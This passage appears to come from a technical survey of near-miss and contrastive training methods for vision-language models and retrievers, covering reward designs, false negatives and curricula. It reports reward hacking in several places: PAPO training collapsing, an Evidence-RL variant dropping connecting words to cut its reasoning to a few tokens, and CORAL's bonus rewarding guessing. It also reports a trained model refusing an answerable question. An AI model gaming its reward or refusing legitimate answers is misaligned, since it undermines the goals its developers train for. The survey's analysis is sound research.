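Accuracy with the real image rose by nearly 7 points (95% confidence interval 0.75 to 12.5). But accuracy with a blank image rose by 7.5 points, so by this comparison CORAL benefited no more from the images than the model it started from. The comparison with shuffled images is more favorable, since the advantage of the real image over the shuffled one grew from 12.8 to 16.5 points, though this change could be due to chance. CORAL also had fewer cases in which it was wrong with the real image and right with the shuffled one (6.0% against 14.0%).

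The last column shows that CORAL gave the same answer for shuffled images much more often than before, which is the opposite of what the bonus was meant to encourage. This does not show that the bonus failed on the pairs it used, because a shuffled image is not a near-miss. The result also does not rule out that CORAL learned to guess during training, because the test always took the model's most likely output, which hides any randomness.

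The answer format also changed. CORAL gives a short answer directly, while the original model reasons at length first, and a small disturbance early in a long chain of reasoning can change its conclusion. The change in format may partly explain why CORAL's answers are steadier. It may also explain part of the 16-point rise without an image, if CORAL answers questions that the original model declined to answer.

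Three of the four benchmarks also supplied training pairs, and Zafar and colleagues acknowledge an overlap between training and test data. Accuracy rose by 15 points on PMC-VQA, 11 on SLAKE and 6 on VQA-RAD, the one benchmark that supplied no pairs. It fell by 5 on PathVQA, which supplied the most. Only the gain on PMC-VQA was clearly larger than chance would produce.

Zafar and colleagues report no run with the correctness reward alone on the same questions, and none with random partner images, so we can't tell what the near-misses contributed. The gain may come from the additional medical training or the shorter format. They call the method a useful but incomplete corrective.

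### Rewarding a gap in probability

Other methods compare the original image with a damaged version of it, which removes the need to find a partner. Wang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Perception-Aware Policy Optimization for Multimodal Reasoning*, sorted 200 errors made by a model trained with GRPO and attributed 67% of them to misreading the image. Their method, PAPO, hides part of the image, typically 60% of it in randomly chosen squares. It then computes how much likelier the model's own answer o is with the full image I than with the masked one:

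r = π(o | q, I) / π(o | q, I_mask)

PAPO adds γ(r − log r − 1) to the GRPO objective, where γ is a weight and r is an answer's probability with the full image divided by its probability with the masked one. The expression in brackets estimates the divergence between the model's behaviour with and without parts of the image hidden. If an answer has a probability of 0.30 with the full image and 0.15 with the masked one, r is 2 and the expression is 0.31. If the masked probability falls to 0.03, r is 10 and the expression is 6.7. It has no upper limit, and the model can raise it by unlearning its answers for masked images, just as it could with the swap loss in preference training. The expression is also positive when r is below 1, so it rewards a difference in either direction.

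Training with too large a weight shows the effect. These are average accuracies for a 3-billion-parameter model, in per cent.

| Weight γ | 0 (GRPO) | 0.005 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 47.92 | 48.55 | 49.26 | 49.92 | 34.38 |

At 0.04 the model collapsed. Wang and colleagues found that a collapsed model writes unrelated words in the middle of its reasoning. As the collapse develops, the model's entropy, a measure of how unpredictable its word choices are, rises for both the full and the masked image. Larger models collapsed sooner, and the 7-billion-parameter version already failed at 0.02. Models trained with the whole image blacked out also collapsed sooner. The researchers think blacking out the whole image rewards a model for attending to an image regardless of what it shows.

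Their remedy, penalising entropy with both images, prevented the collapse of the larger model and gave it an average accuracy of 61.66%, compared with 58.78% for GRPO. Penalising entropy only with the full image gave 61.12%, and a stronger penalty on drift from the reference model gave 60.42%. An entropy penalty would also discourage the guessing rewarded by CORAL's bonus.

More than half of PAPO's gain on the larger model came from one counting test, where accuracy rose from 73.9% to 89.8%. PAPO's gains over GRPO, around 4 to 5%, are a better guide to its effect than the paper's largest relative improvement, 17.5%. That improvement is over DAPO, a variant of GRPO without the penalty on drift, and the DAPO baseline had collapsed late in training.

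*CFPO* (Yu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) damages the image information inside the model. Wherever the attention from a word of the question to a part of the image is more than two standard deviations above the mean, CFPO replaces that part's contribution with the average over the whole image. It then rewards the same kind of divergence as PAPO. On ten benchmarks, a 3-billion-parameter model scored 53.88% with GRPO, 54.59% with PAPO and 55.30% with CFPO. With DAPO as the base method, the scores were 55.60% for DAPO alone, 57.24% with PAPO and 58.49% with CFPO.

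The choice of replacement matters. Adding noise gave 55.01%, nearly as good as using the image average, but using the text average gave 53.87%, no better than GRPO. Loosening the threshold to one standard deviation gave 54.62%, and tightening it to three gave 54.38%. CFPO has the same instability as PAPO. With DAPO, doubling the weight from 0.01 to 0.02 lowered accuracy from 57.38% to 56.37%, while keeping it at 0.01 and adding an entropy penalty raised accuracy to 58.49%.

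CFPO identifies the important parts of an image by where the model already focuses. If a model focuses on a hospital's mark to make a diagnosis, hiding the mark would change the answer a great deal, and CFPO's added term would reward that change. The correctness reward discourages this shortcut only when the mark leads to wrong answers. PAPO's random masks have a similar weakness because they remove both evidence and shortcuts.

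### Rewarding "unknown"

A divergence term rewards the model for behaving differently when the evidence is gone, without specifying what it should do. Xu, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *DeFacto*, specify it: the model should answer "unknown". They built about 100,000 training images by having one model list the things that a question concerns and a detector find them in the picture. Each question then comes with three versions of its image:

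| Image | Rewarded answer | Penalised answer |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Correct answer | "Unknown" |
| Evidence hidden | "Unknown" | Any other answer, most of all the correct one |
| Irrelevant parts hidden | Correct answer | "Unknown" |

A correct answer with the evidence hidden can only come from the prior or a remaining cue, so it receives the largest penalty. Random guessing no longer helps, because a guess loses points whenever the evidence is missing. The third version is a hard positive. Without it, a model could answer "unknown" whenever it detected a mask. The model might still learn to distinguish masks over prominent objects from masks over background, since the detector places the first kind on whatever the question mentions.

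The model also has to mark the region it used, and gets a further reward if the region overlaps the evidence. The ablation compares the full method with GRPO on the same data without the rewards for abstaining and for choosing the right region. The first column gives the accuracy of the original Qwen2.5-VL-7B, and all figures are percentages.

| Benchmark | Before training | GRPO without these rewards | Full method |
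|---|---|---|---|
| VQA v2 | 67.0 | 70.4 | 72.1 |
| OKVQA | 58.9 | 56.9 | 61.7 |
| ScienceQA | 83.0 | 85.9 | 83.6 |
| VSR (spatial relations) | 63.6 | 58.4 | 71.0 |
| DocVQA (documents) | 92.0 | 85.4 | 94.0 |
| TextVQA (text in photographs) | 79.1 | 72.8 | 82.9 |

The two rewards together raised accuracy by up to 12.6 points. On four of the six benchmarks, however, the version without them scored below the untrained model, so much of the gain there only recovers accuracy lost in the earlier training. On DocVQA, this recovery accounts for 6.6 of the 8.6 points gained. The full method added the reward for "unknown" and the region reward at the same time, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from the reward for "unknown".

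On 1,500 questions for which people had marked the evidence, the two rewards raised accuracy from 56.8% to 60.8%. A combined score for correct answers with well-placed regions rose from 20.9 to 35.5. The model trained with the full method answered "unknown" 64.1% of the time when the researchers hid the marked evidence, and 61.4% of the time when they replaced the whole image. With two earlier methods, the rate was between 33% and 46%. Although the full method trained the model for this situation, it still gave an answer more than a third of the time.

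Hiding the fluid in an X-ray trains a model to detect that the fluid is hidden. The model may not recognise a clear lung in the same place, and DeFacto has no near-miss examples that would train it to do so.

### Keeping the penalty small

ProSR limits how much the model can gain by exploiting the reward. The model also answers each question with a blank image. If the two answers differ, there is no penalty. If they are the same, Li and colleagues compare how the model's uncertainty rises and falls over the two chains of reasoning, which gives a similarity s between 0 and 1. The penalty is zero up to s = 0.4, then rises linearly to 1 at s = 1. It has a weight of 0.1 in the reward, so it can subtract at most a tenth of what a correct answer adds.

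Even at the full penalty of 0.1, uniform guessing among four options earns more than a fixed answer only when the fixed answer is right less than 32.5% of the time, compared with 62.5% under CORAL's reward. A fixed answer that is right with probability a earns a − 0.1. Guessing produces matching answers a quarter of the time, so it earns 0.25 − 0.025 = 0.225.

Adding this penalty to GRPO raised average accuracy on the five benchmarks from 64.0% to 67.1% and lowered the share of answers that stayed the same with a blank image from 57.9% to 43.8%. ProSR's second penalty, for uncertainty that rises again late in the reasoning, raised accuracy to 66.4% on its own, although it does not compare images. With both penalties, accuracy was 69.3%, the share of unchanged answers was 33.8%, and accuracy with blank images fell from 53.5% to 32.1%.

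Part of that fall follows from the training, which penalised the model for treating blank images like real ones. A model could avoid this penalty by learning to recognise blank images, which are far easier to spot than near-misses. The gain on real images is better evidence of improvement, but the success of the second penalty shows that steadier reasoning can also produce such a gain. All these results come from one base model.

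### Comparing the evidence with other parts of the image

The reward in *Evidence-RL* depends on where in the image a change takes place. For an answer y and a region Ω, it measures how much the answer loses when the region disappears:

s(Ω) = log π(y | I, q) − log π(y | I without Ω, q)

The "evidence" region is the box around an object that the dataset's annotations connect with the question. The researchers remove it inside the model by replacing its contents with the average of its surroundings. They do the same to three other regions of equal size, as placebo controls within each example. To compute the margin m, they take the difference between the drop for the evidence and the mean drop for the other three, divide it by their standard deviation, and compress the result to between −1 and 1. If masking any region disturbs the model, all four drops are large and the margin stays near zero.

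The reward multiplies correctness by a gate that depends on this margin, and adds a small term to break ties:

R = correctness × ½[1 + tanh(m/0.2)] + 0.1m

When the margin is zero, the gate is 0.5, so a correct answer earns half. The gate is 0.88 at a margin of 0.2 and 0.12 at −0.2. A completely wrong answer earns only the last term, which is at most 0.1. A model therefore earns very little just by changing its answer or becoming more sensitive to the image in general. In one counting example, two answers of "4" were both correct, but one earned 0.78 while the other earned 0.11 because it did not depend on the evidence region.

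The researchers trained Qwen3.5-9B with four rewards on the same 15,314 examples. Average accuracy on nine benchmarks was 62.5% before training. It rose to 73.8% with the gated reward but fell to 61.2% with correctness alone, 60.7% with VPPO, which weights training by how strongly each word depends on the image, and 41.1% with PAPO. Accuracy was so low with PAPO because the model collapsed again, falling into repetitive loops and using up its 24,000-token limit in 58% of cases.

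This is the largest gain over a matched correctness-only run among the methods here, but it seems to reflect more than better image reading. The advantage averaged 8.5 points on the five benchmarks chosen to test visual grounding and 17.6 points on the four general ones. On MMMU, a test of university-level questions, training for correctness alone lowered accuracy from 66.2% to 36.0%, while the gated reward raised it to 75.7%. On VLMsAreBlind, a test of simple visual perception, both rewards raised accuracy by more than 26 points, and their final scores differed by 0.2 points. Much of the advantage therefore came from avoiding accuracy losses that the correctness-only reward caused on other benchmarks. On Qwen3-VL-8B, the method's average gain over the untrained model was only 1.3 points.

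To check whether the margin follows the evidence, the researchers replaced the annotated box with one around a random object. The average margin fell from 0.268 to 0.015. This supports using the margin to measure reliance on the evidence, but testing whether the gain in accuracy depends on boxing the evidence would require training a model with random boxes.

The model exploited even this reward when the researchers averaged the margin over the whole chain of reasoning. It learned to leave out connecting words, which had low margins, and keep the names of objects. On counting questions, its reasoning shrank to an average of 3.6 tokens, with outputs such as "The beds/2", compared with 49.3 tokens for the version that scores only the final answer. Training rewards were higher than with that version, but average benchmark accuracy was slightly lower.

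The trained model also became less likely to answer from general knowledge. Some ScienceQA questions come with only a blank placeholder image. One asks whether a cement truck weighs 20 tons, 20 pounds or 20 ounces. The original model chose correctly, while the trained one replied that it could not determine this from the image. The researchers regard this as the intended behaviour, though a user who asked that question would probably still want the answer "20 tons".

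## Near-misses whose correct answer is the same

All of these methods assume that the second input has a different correct answer. When the answer is the same, the pair is a false negative, and training pushes the model to find a difference that does not matter. The *contamination rate* f is the share of near-miss pairs that are false negatives. In VQA v2, where workers picked each partner image by hand, f was about 9%. It can be much higher with automatic retrieval, because nearly identical inputs usually have the same answer.

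A low rate of labelling errors is enough to cause this. Suppose 4% of labels are wrong and a program looks for partners with a different label. Among moderately similar images, half may really have a different answer. Then 48% of the moderately similar images correctly carry a different label and 2% carry one by mistake, so f is 4%. Among the closest images, perhaps only 5% have a different answer. Then 4.8% correctly carry a different label and 3.8% carry one by mistake, so f rises to 44%.

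### What contamination does to training

A contrastive loss gives these mistakes extra weight. The earlier worked example had a temperature of 0.1, a positive at similarity 0.9, a near-miss at 0.8 and 100 random negatives at 0.1. If the negatives also include a second, unlabelled correct match at 0.9, 71% of the push drives that match away, even though it is only one of 102 negatives. The near-miss's share falls from 92% to 26%.

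More generally, suppose that a share f of the hard negatives are false and that their similarity to the anchor is higher than that of the genuine ones by Δ. Their share of the push on hard negatives is then

f e^(Δ/τ) / ( f e^(Δ/τ) + 1 − f )

With f = 10% and Δ = 0.1, this is 23% at a temperature of 0.1 and 45% at 0.05. Robinson and colleagues' class-prior correction offsets this only on average.

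CORAL's reward gives a model 1 point for answering correctly on the original image and a bonus of 0.5 if its answer for the partner image is different. On a false negative, a model that reads both images perfectly gives the same answer twice and gets no bonus. At a contamination rate of f, its average bonus is 0.5 × (1 − f), and a model can get the remaining 0.5 × f only by answering wrongly on at least one of the two images. Random guessing among four options gets an average bonus of 0.375 whatever f is, so when f is above 25%, a guesser gets a larger average bonus than a perfect reader. The perfect reader still gets a higher total reward because it always gets the point for correctness.

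To get the most reward from a contaminated pair, a model would have to treat the two images differently, perhaps by memorising images that occur only as partners. If it instead gives the right answer with probability p to each image of a contaminated yes-or-no pair, its average reward is p + 0.5 × 2p(1 − p) = 2p − p², which is highest when p is 1. At p = 0.9, however, the reward is only 0.01 below that maximum, compared with 0.1 under a reward for correctness alone, so contaminated pairs do little to discourage occasional errors.

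### CORAL's pairing rule

CORAL may well have many such pairs. Zafar and colleagues pair each image with the most similar image whose recorded answer is different, but that answer may belong to another question. Suppose the original question is "Is there fluid around the lungs?" and the answer is "yes". The most similar scan may have been recorded with the question "Which organ is this?" and the answer "lung". The two answers differ, so the scans are paired even if the second one also shows fluid.

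For such pairs, the labels don't indicate whether the answer to the original question has changed. If the right answer is yes for 80% of scans and no for the rest, two random scans have the same answer 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²), and two very similar scans presumably have the same answer more often.

An image could even be paired with itself, because medical datasets often list several questions about one image as separate entries. Unless the program excludes the original image, the nearest entry with a different answer may be the same image with another question. The similarities within CORAL's pairs reach 1.00, which self-pairing would produce, though duplicate files or rounding could also explain it.

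This is an inference from the published rule, and the training code may contain checks that the description leaves out. Zafar and colleagues announced the release of their code and model weights, but in August 2026 the paper's page on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data, listed no linked model or dataset. For VQA v2, ten people answered the original question for each new image, which avoided the problem.

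### What rechecking found

The best measurements come from search datasets. MS MARCO, a collection of questions from a search engine, has about 8.8 million passages, and annotators marked an average of 1.1 as correct for each question. Training normally treats all the others as wrong. In *RocketQA*, Qu, Ding and colleagues (2020) examined the top-ranked unmarked passages for 100 questions and found that about 70% were correct or highly relevant. For a question about the name of the test for a ruptured Achilles tendon, the top-ranked unmarked passage correctly named the Thompson test.

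Qu and colleagues also measured the effect on training. Their score was the average of 1 divided by the rank of the first marked passage, multiplied by 100. A retriever trained with random negatives scored 33.32. Adding top-ranked passages as hard negatives lowered the score to 26.03, but adding them after filtering raised it to 36.38. The filter was a *cross-encoder*, a slower model that reads the question and passage together, and they kept only passages it scored below 0.1.

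The survey *Negative Sampling Techniques in Information Retrieval* (2026) attributes a 12.1% improvement on MS MARCO to handling false negatives, based on a comparison of RocketQA with an earlier system. That overstates the effect of filtering them out, because RocketQA also used more random negatives and extra training data. *Condenser* (2021), a paper on pretraining retrievers, however, reports that unfiltered negatives improved its model, and conjectures that a better retriever finds better negatives.

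Thakur, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Hard Negatives, Hard Lessons*, rechecked the hard negatives in six datasets. They used GPT-4o-mini to flag suspicious ones and the stronger GPT-4o to make the final decision.

| Dataset | Hard negatives per query | Queries with at least one false negative |
|---|---|---|
| MS MARCO | 25 | 67% |
| FiQA (finance) | 15 | 33% |
| Natural Questions | 98 | 33% |
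| FEVER | 20 | 12% |
| HotpotQA | 20 | 6% |
| SciDocsRR (scientific papers) | 20 | 3% |

(Thakur and colleagues give 56% for MS MARCO in their text, but their counts, 326,301 of 485,823 queries, give 67%.)

These percentages are not f, because each query has many hard negatives. Of the affected queries, 58% had one false negative, 19% had two, and fewer than 1% had eight or more. More than 90% of the affected queries came from MS MARCO, so f for that dataset was roughly 4 to 7%. Qu and colleagues' 70% covers only the top-ranked passages, so both figures could be right if most false negatives rank near the top.

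The judge, GPT-4o, also makes mistakes. On 670 pairs, its agreement with people had a Cohen's kappa of 0.39, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. One query asked whether *Latin Mass Magazine* or *Saveur* was a food magazine. GPT-4o accepted a passage about a third magazine, *Food & Wine*, as a correct match, so relabelling wrongly turned a good near-miss into a positive.

Thakur and colleagues then trained two retrievers on different versions of the data. The table gives average scores for the top ten results, on a scale of 0 to 100, both across all 16 test datasets and across the seven not used in training.

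| Treatment of false negatives | E5, small (110 million parameters) | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Left in | 50.8 / 42.5 | 50.4 / 44.1 |
| Whole query removed | 50.6 / 42.3 | – |
| Only the false negatives removed | 51.1 / 43.1 | 50.2 / 43.3 |
| Relabelled as correct | 51.5 / 44.5 | 51.8 / 45.4 |

Removing the false negatives helped the small model slightly but did not help the larger one. Most of the gain came from using them as additional correct matches. Near-miss training could likewise use its false negatives as hard positives, which most near-miss datasets lack.

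Test sets have the same problem when a negated caption fits many pictures. Sammani and colleagues found that CLIP's first result was the picture marked correct for only 24% of such queries, but their model judge accepted the first result for about 40%. So for at least 16% of queries, or about a fifth of CLIP's recorded errors, the judge accepted a picture that the benchmark counted as wrong. This does not measure f, because it covers only the first result and depends on the judge. Sammani and colleagues warn that synthetic training data for negation can contain many false negatives for the same reason.

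### Setting a limit on similarity

The easiest remedy is to reject candidates that are too similar to the query. Some methods skip the first few search results, and others reject everything above a fixed score. In *NV-Retriever*, Moreira, Osmulski and colleagues (2024) keep a candidate only if its score is below 95% of the positive's.

If the positive scores 0.9, the limit is 0.855 and a near-miss at 0.8 stays. If the positive scores 0.6, the limit drops to 0.57. In that second case, a fixed limit of 0.7 would let in a candidate at 0.65, which matches the query better than the marked answer. The rule uses only the scores from the search itself, and developers still use it. *Nemotron ColEmbed V2* (2026) describes retrievers for page images that were trained with the same 95% limit.

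The most informative near-misses also score close to the positive. A passage that differs from the right one only in the year could easily exceed the limit. For pairs of images, the same limit would be a similarity of 0.95, because an image's similarity to itself is 1. The average similarity is 0.967 for CORAL's pairs and 0.947 for the edited pairs of Deng and colleagues, so the limit would discard many genuine near-misses. SimANS, a method described in *Dense Text Retrieval based on Pretrained Language Models* (2022), picks negatives of moderate similarity, which leaves out the hardest ones as well.

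A cross-encoder judges the content of a passage more closely, but *Condenser* estimates that this takes thousands of times as much computation as finding the negatives. Filtering with a cross-encoder can also remove good negatives. After filtering, RocketQA's example of a hard negative for the Achilles question was a passage about ultrasound measurements of children's tendons, which is easy to reject.

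Thakur and colleagues had six cross-encoders rank the hard negatives, then took as many from the top of each ranking as GPT-4o had flagged as false negatives. GPT-4o had flagged at most 64% of these top-ranked passages on HotpotQA and 53% on FiQA. If GPT-4o was right, filtering out the top-ranked passages would have removed many genuine negatives and kept an equal number of false ones. The cross-encoders may have learned some of these errors, since their own training data probably contained the same false negatives.

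### Cancelling suspected matches

Unlabelled pictures have no marked answers to compare. In *Boosting Contrastive Self-Supervised Learning with False Negative Cancellation*, Huynh, Kornblith and colleagues (2020) compare every negative with several extra crops of the anchor picture. If the anchor shows only a dog's head, a picture of another dog's fur may not resemble it, but may resemble an extra crop that shows the first dog's fur. The negatives most similar to any crop count as suspected false negatives. The method then either leaves them out of the loss (elimination) or treats them as positives (attraction).

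On ImageNet, SimCLR's accuracy rose from 66.41% to 67.43% with elimination and 68.16% with attraction, although only about 40% of the suspected false negatives were real. Wrongly eliminating a few negatives does little harm because each anchor has 8,190 of them. Attraction is more sensitive to these errors, and it lowered accuracy below SimCLR's when Huynh and colleagues used the anchor alone to find false negatives.

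Here a false negative is a picture of the same kind of object, but in near-miss training two inputs can show the same kind of thing and still need different answers. For example, the nearest neighbour of a chest X-ray with fluid may be a similar X-ray without it. Elimination would discard that pair, and attraction would teach the model to give both scans the same embedding. Each input also has only one near-miss partner, so there is no large pool of negatives to make up for a wrong decision.

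### Relabelling with a language model

Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *ARHN*, use Qwen3-32B, an openly available language model, to check ten hard negatives per query. The model extracts the part of each passage that answers the query, if there is one, then ranks these excerpts by how well they answer it. Negatives whose excerpts rank above the original positive's become positives, and those whose excerpts rank below it are removed. Only passages without an excerpt stay as negatives.

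On average, the model relabelled 1.6 of the ten negatives and removed another 2.2. E5 then scored 52.1 on the same 16 test datasets, compared with 50.8 with unchanged data, 51.1 with the 95% limit and 51.5 with Thakur and colleagues' relabelled data. Relabelling alone gave 51.1 and removal alone 51.0, so the gain depended on combining them. A retriever based on the 7-billion-parameter model Mistral-7B improved from 54.6 to 55.4.

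The labelling took 16 high-end graphics processors. When a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, did the labelling, it relabelled 3.1 negatives per query and removed 3.9, and the retriever's score fell to 50.1, lower than with unchanged data. Even the 32-billion-parameter model's agreement with people was only 0.37 on Cohen's kappa.

ARHN's rules also remove many near-misses. Suppose a query asks when an event took place and a passage gives the wrong year. The instructions tell the model to copy any relevant excerpt and to rank an excerpt with a different answer below the positive. This passage gets an excerpt and a low rank, so the method removes it. Most of the remaining text doesn't address the question. This filtering may suit a search engine, but it discards the contrast between two answers that near-miss training is meant to teach.

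One of the published examples is harder to classify. For a query about normal eye pressure, the marked passage gives a range of 12 to 21 and two removed passages give 10 to 21. Someone searching the web would accept either range, but for a model that has to report what its passage contains, the answers differ and the pair would be a genuine near-miss. So f depends on the task as well as the data.

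### Choosing the altered input to fit the question

Whether an alteration changes the correct answer can also depend on the question. Playing a video backwards changes the answer to "Did she open the door or close it?" but not to "What colour is the door?" Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied this in *PaMi-VDPO*, using a swap loss in which the altered clip can be a crop, a shuffled version or another part of the same video.

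To isolate the effect, they had GPT-4o select 3,000 questions about time, for which shuffling the frames should matter, and compared them with 3,000 questions picked at random. Training with shuffled clips on the time questions reduced hallucinations and preserved general performance. On the random set, general performance fell and the loss was less stable. This fits the contamination explanation, although questions about time may also be more useful for training regardless of shuffling.

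Their method uses two altered clips for each question and gives more weight to the one that changes the model's output more. If d₁ and d₂ are the Jensen-Shannon divergences between the output for the original clip and the outputs for the altered ones, the weight of the first clip is

α₁ = e^(d₁) / ( e^(d₁) + e^(d₂) )

With natural logarithms, this divergence can't exceed log 2, so the less favoured clip still gets at least one third of the weight. The method therefore reduces the influence of a false negative but never removes it. The two weights add up to 1 even if neither clip changes the correct answer.

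With a single altered clip, the score on a hallucination benchmark rose by 2.6 points, but the average on general benchmarks fell by 1.1. With two weighted clips, these scores rose by 5.3 and 1.2 points. When the two clips were weighted equally, the gains were 4.6 and 0.4, so most of the improvement on the hallucination benchmark came from using two different alterations. Running the model on more clips takes extra computation, but no outside model has to label them.

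However, this weighting can't distinguish an alteration that doesn't matter from one that matters but that the model fails to detect, because the output stays the same in both cases. In the second case the model is following its answer prior, and the pair is the kind it should learn from. Weighting pairs by how much the output changes gives that pair less influence and favours differences the model can already detect.

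### Building in the difference

One can also change the decisive detail on purpose, instead of looking for a partner and checking it afterwards. CausalNeg, a search method by Zhang and colleagues, does this with written passages that each break one requirement of the query. It can therefore keep very similar pairs without a limit on similarity.

Their analysis of 600 ordinary generated negatives supports making such specific changes. Passages that clustered with real text named a wrong entity 15 percentage points more often than those that clustered separately, and were too general 25 points less often. Vague passages are safe negatives because they are unlikely to answer the query by accident, but the retriever learns little from them.

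Zhang and colleagues present generation as a way to avoid false negatives, but it works only if the language model breaks the intended requirement. A passage that replaces "1969" with "the year of the first Moon landing" still gives the right date. Generating passages also takes more computation than applying a similarity limit. Checking is still worthwhile, since human checkers rejected about a tenth of the edited inference data from Kaushik and colleagues and about a tenth of the difficult passages from Qiu and colleagues.

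## How similar the pairs should be and in what order to show them

Even when the labels are correct, researchers must decide how similar the two inputs in a pair should be and whether to start training with easy pairs. They usually discuss both questions in terms of "difficulty", which can refer to three different things. The first is the similarity of the two inputs, which does not depend on the model. The second is the model's current error on the pair, which depends on the model and changes during training. The third is label noise, which can look like difficulty because a model that answers a mislabelled pair correctly has a high error on it.

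| Pair of chest X-rays | Similarity | Model's error | Labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| One patient before and after doctors drain a large effusion | high | low | right |
| Two patients, one with a thin rim of fluid and one with none | lower | high | right |
| One patient on two days, with fluid both times, but one scan recorded as clear | high | high | wrong |

A program that ranks pairs by error alone cannot distinguish the thin rim of fluid from the recording mistake. *Label-aware Hard Negative Sampling Strategies with Momentum Contrastive Learning* (Kim, Jin and colleagues, 2024) uses all three kinds of information to choose negatives for detecting hate speech that contains no openly hateful words. Its method drops candidates with the same label as the anchor, then multiplies each remaining candidate's similarity to the anchor by the probability that the model gives it the anchor's label.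 A candidate with similarity 0.9 and probability 0.2 scores 0.18, below one with 0.6 and 0.7, which scores 0.42. BERT's average score over four datasets rose from 62.3 with ordinary training to 65.6 with this method. But a mislabelled candidate can pass the label check, and it tends to score highly on both factors and so rank near the top of the list.

### Why easy pairs teach little and hard ones can do damage

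Suppose a classifier computes a score s = w·φ(x) from the embedding φ(x) and answers "yes" with probability σ(s). If "yes" is right for x and "no" is right for x′, the gradient of the pair's loss with respect to w is

−[1 − σ(s)] φ(x) + σ(s′) φ(x′)

When the model gives both right answers a probability of 99%, each embedding has a weight of only 0.01 in the gradient, so training on the pair barely changes the model. When it gives "yes" a probability of 50% for both inputs, the gradient is −½[φ(x) − φ(x′)], so the model learns only from the difference between the embeddings. If the embeddings are nearly identical, their large contributions to the gradient almost cancel, and the remainder can come from any small difference between the inputs, including a trace left by the editing software.

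A model that answers "yes" with 99% probability for both scans gets a large gradient from the near-miss, where the correct answer is "no", and almost none from the original. If the scans' embeddings are nearly identical, this gradient lowers the probability of "yes" for both, until the original has the large error. The model can swing between the two answers without learning to tell the scans apart. A mislabelled pair produces the same large gradient.

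Face recognition offers an early example of training that fails because its negatives are too hard. Schroff, Kalenichenko and Philbin (2015), in *FaceNet*, trained an encoder on triplets: an anchor face, another photograph of the same person, and a photograph of somebody else. With squared distances d₊ to the same person and d₋ to the other, the loss is

L = max(0, d₊ − d₋ + 0.2)

If d₊ = 0.5, a stranger at a distance of 1.0 gives a loss of zero, so the encoder learns nothing from that triplet. A stranger at 0.3 gives a loss of 0.4. Mapping every face to the same point would make all distances zero and the loss 0.2, so the encoder can halve its loss on triplets this hard by discarding all information about faces. Schroff and colleagues found that choosing the hardest negatives could cause this collapse early in training.

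Schroff and colleagues recommend *semi-hard* negatives, which are further from the anchor than the matching face is, but by less than the margin of 0.2. If the matching face is at 0.5, a stranger at 0.6 qualifies and gives a loss of 0.1. Every semi-hard triplet has a loss below 0.2, so mapping all faces to the same point would increase the loss to 0.2. They also looked for hard examples only within each batch of about 1,800 faces, because mislabelled and badly photographed faces would dominate a search through the whole collection.

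### Which negatives a model needs

Cai, Frankle and colleagues measured the effect of similarity more systematically in *Are all negatives created equal in contrastive instance discrimination?* (2020). They trained encoders on ImageNet with MoCo v2, a contrastive method for unlabelled pictures. At every step, they ranked the negatives by their current similarity to the anchor and left out negatives from parts of the ranking. They then measured how well a simple classifier could use the resulting embeddings.

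| Negatives used, by similarity to the anchor | Change in accuracy, in points |
|---|---|
| Top 5% | −0.7 |
| 90th to 95th percentile | −15 |
| 85th to 90th percentile | −47 |
| Bottom 95% | about −5 |

So nearly all the benefit came from the hardest 5% of negatives, but the very hardest could do harm. At a temperature of 0.07, removing the hardest 0.1% raised accuracy from 64.8% to 66.3%. Removing only the false negatives in that 0.1%, those that belonged to the anchor's class, raised it to 66.4%, while removing only those from other classes lowered it to 63.7%. The harm therefore came from the false negatives, and the true negatives in that 0.1% were useful.

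Some of the lowest-ranked negatives were pictures of things closely related to the anchor in content, such as similar breeds of dog. The encoder had learned to place them on the opposite side of the embedding space from the anchor, so the model found them easy to tell apart. This is a good reason not to use a model's own similarity scores to measure how alike two inputs are.

In *Conditional Negative Sampling for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations*, Wu, Mosse and colleagues (2020) used only negatives whose similarity to the anchor fell between a lower and an upper limit, forming a ring around the anchor. They started with a wide ring and narrowed it over the first 100 epochs (passes through the data) to roughly the closest tenth of the negatives. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR10.

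| Negatives | Accuracy, % |
|---|---|
| Random | 81.2 |
| Narrowing ring | 83.9 |
| Ring, without the gradual narrowing | 81.4 |
| Narrowing, without the upper limit | 82.1 |

Without the narrowing, almost all of the gain disappeared. In a separate experiment, Wu, Mosse and colleagues switched to harder negatives at different points in training. Starting with the closest 10% of negatives gave worse embeddings than starting with all of them. After 50 epochs the choice made no difference, and after 100 the closest negatives were best. An untrained encoder's similarity scores mean little, so the negatives it ranks closest are not reliably similar in content. The researchers also suggest that hard negatives can make an encoder concentrate on small and perhaps spurious differences, though they tested the embeddings only on recognition tasks.

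These percentages don't show how similar a near-miss pair should be, because they describe random photographs, and a near-miss is closer to its original than almost any random photograph would be. Almost the only evidence on near-miss pairs is the comparison by Deng and colleagues, in which edited pairs were harder to fit than synthetic ones and gave better results. That comparison covers only two levels of similarity, which is too few to find the best one.

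### Easy first, hard first or random

The narrowing ring is a kind of *curriculum*, a schedule that starts with easier examples. In *When Do Curricula Work?*, Wu, Dyer and Neyshabur (2020) trained more than 25,000 image classifiers to find out whether such schedules help. They counted a picture as easier the more consistently models that hadn't trained on it classified it correctly. Training began with part of the data and added the rest on one of 180 timetables, with the pictures ordered from easiest to hardest, from hardest to easiest or at random.

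With normal training on clean labels, order made no difference. Many schedules beat the average ordinary run, but that is expected when trying 180 of them. For a fair comparison, the researchers grouped 540 ordinary runs into 180 sets of three and took the best set. No schedule did significantly better than that set. On CIFAR10, random order had the best average.

Easy-first training did help in two situations. When training was cut from 17,600 steps to 1,760 or 352, it beat both ordinary training and the hard-first order. It also won clearly when the researchers scrambled 20 to 80% of the labels, at every level of noise. But the best timetables at 20% and 60% noise never included the mislabelled pictures, so the benefit came from leaving out bad data and not from the order.

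The same method could backfire if it is applied to near-miss data one example at a time. If "yes" is right for 80% of the questions, those examples are easy for a model that follows the answer prior, and the near-misses, where "no" is right, are hard. An easy-first schedule would then show the model the originals long before their partners, which would train it to follow the prior. The shortcut's weight cancels only if both members of a pair are in the data together, so a schedule should score and place each pair as a unit.

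### Preference pairs beyond a model's reach

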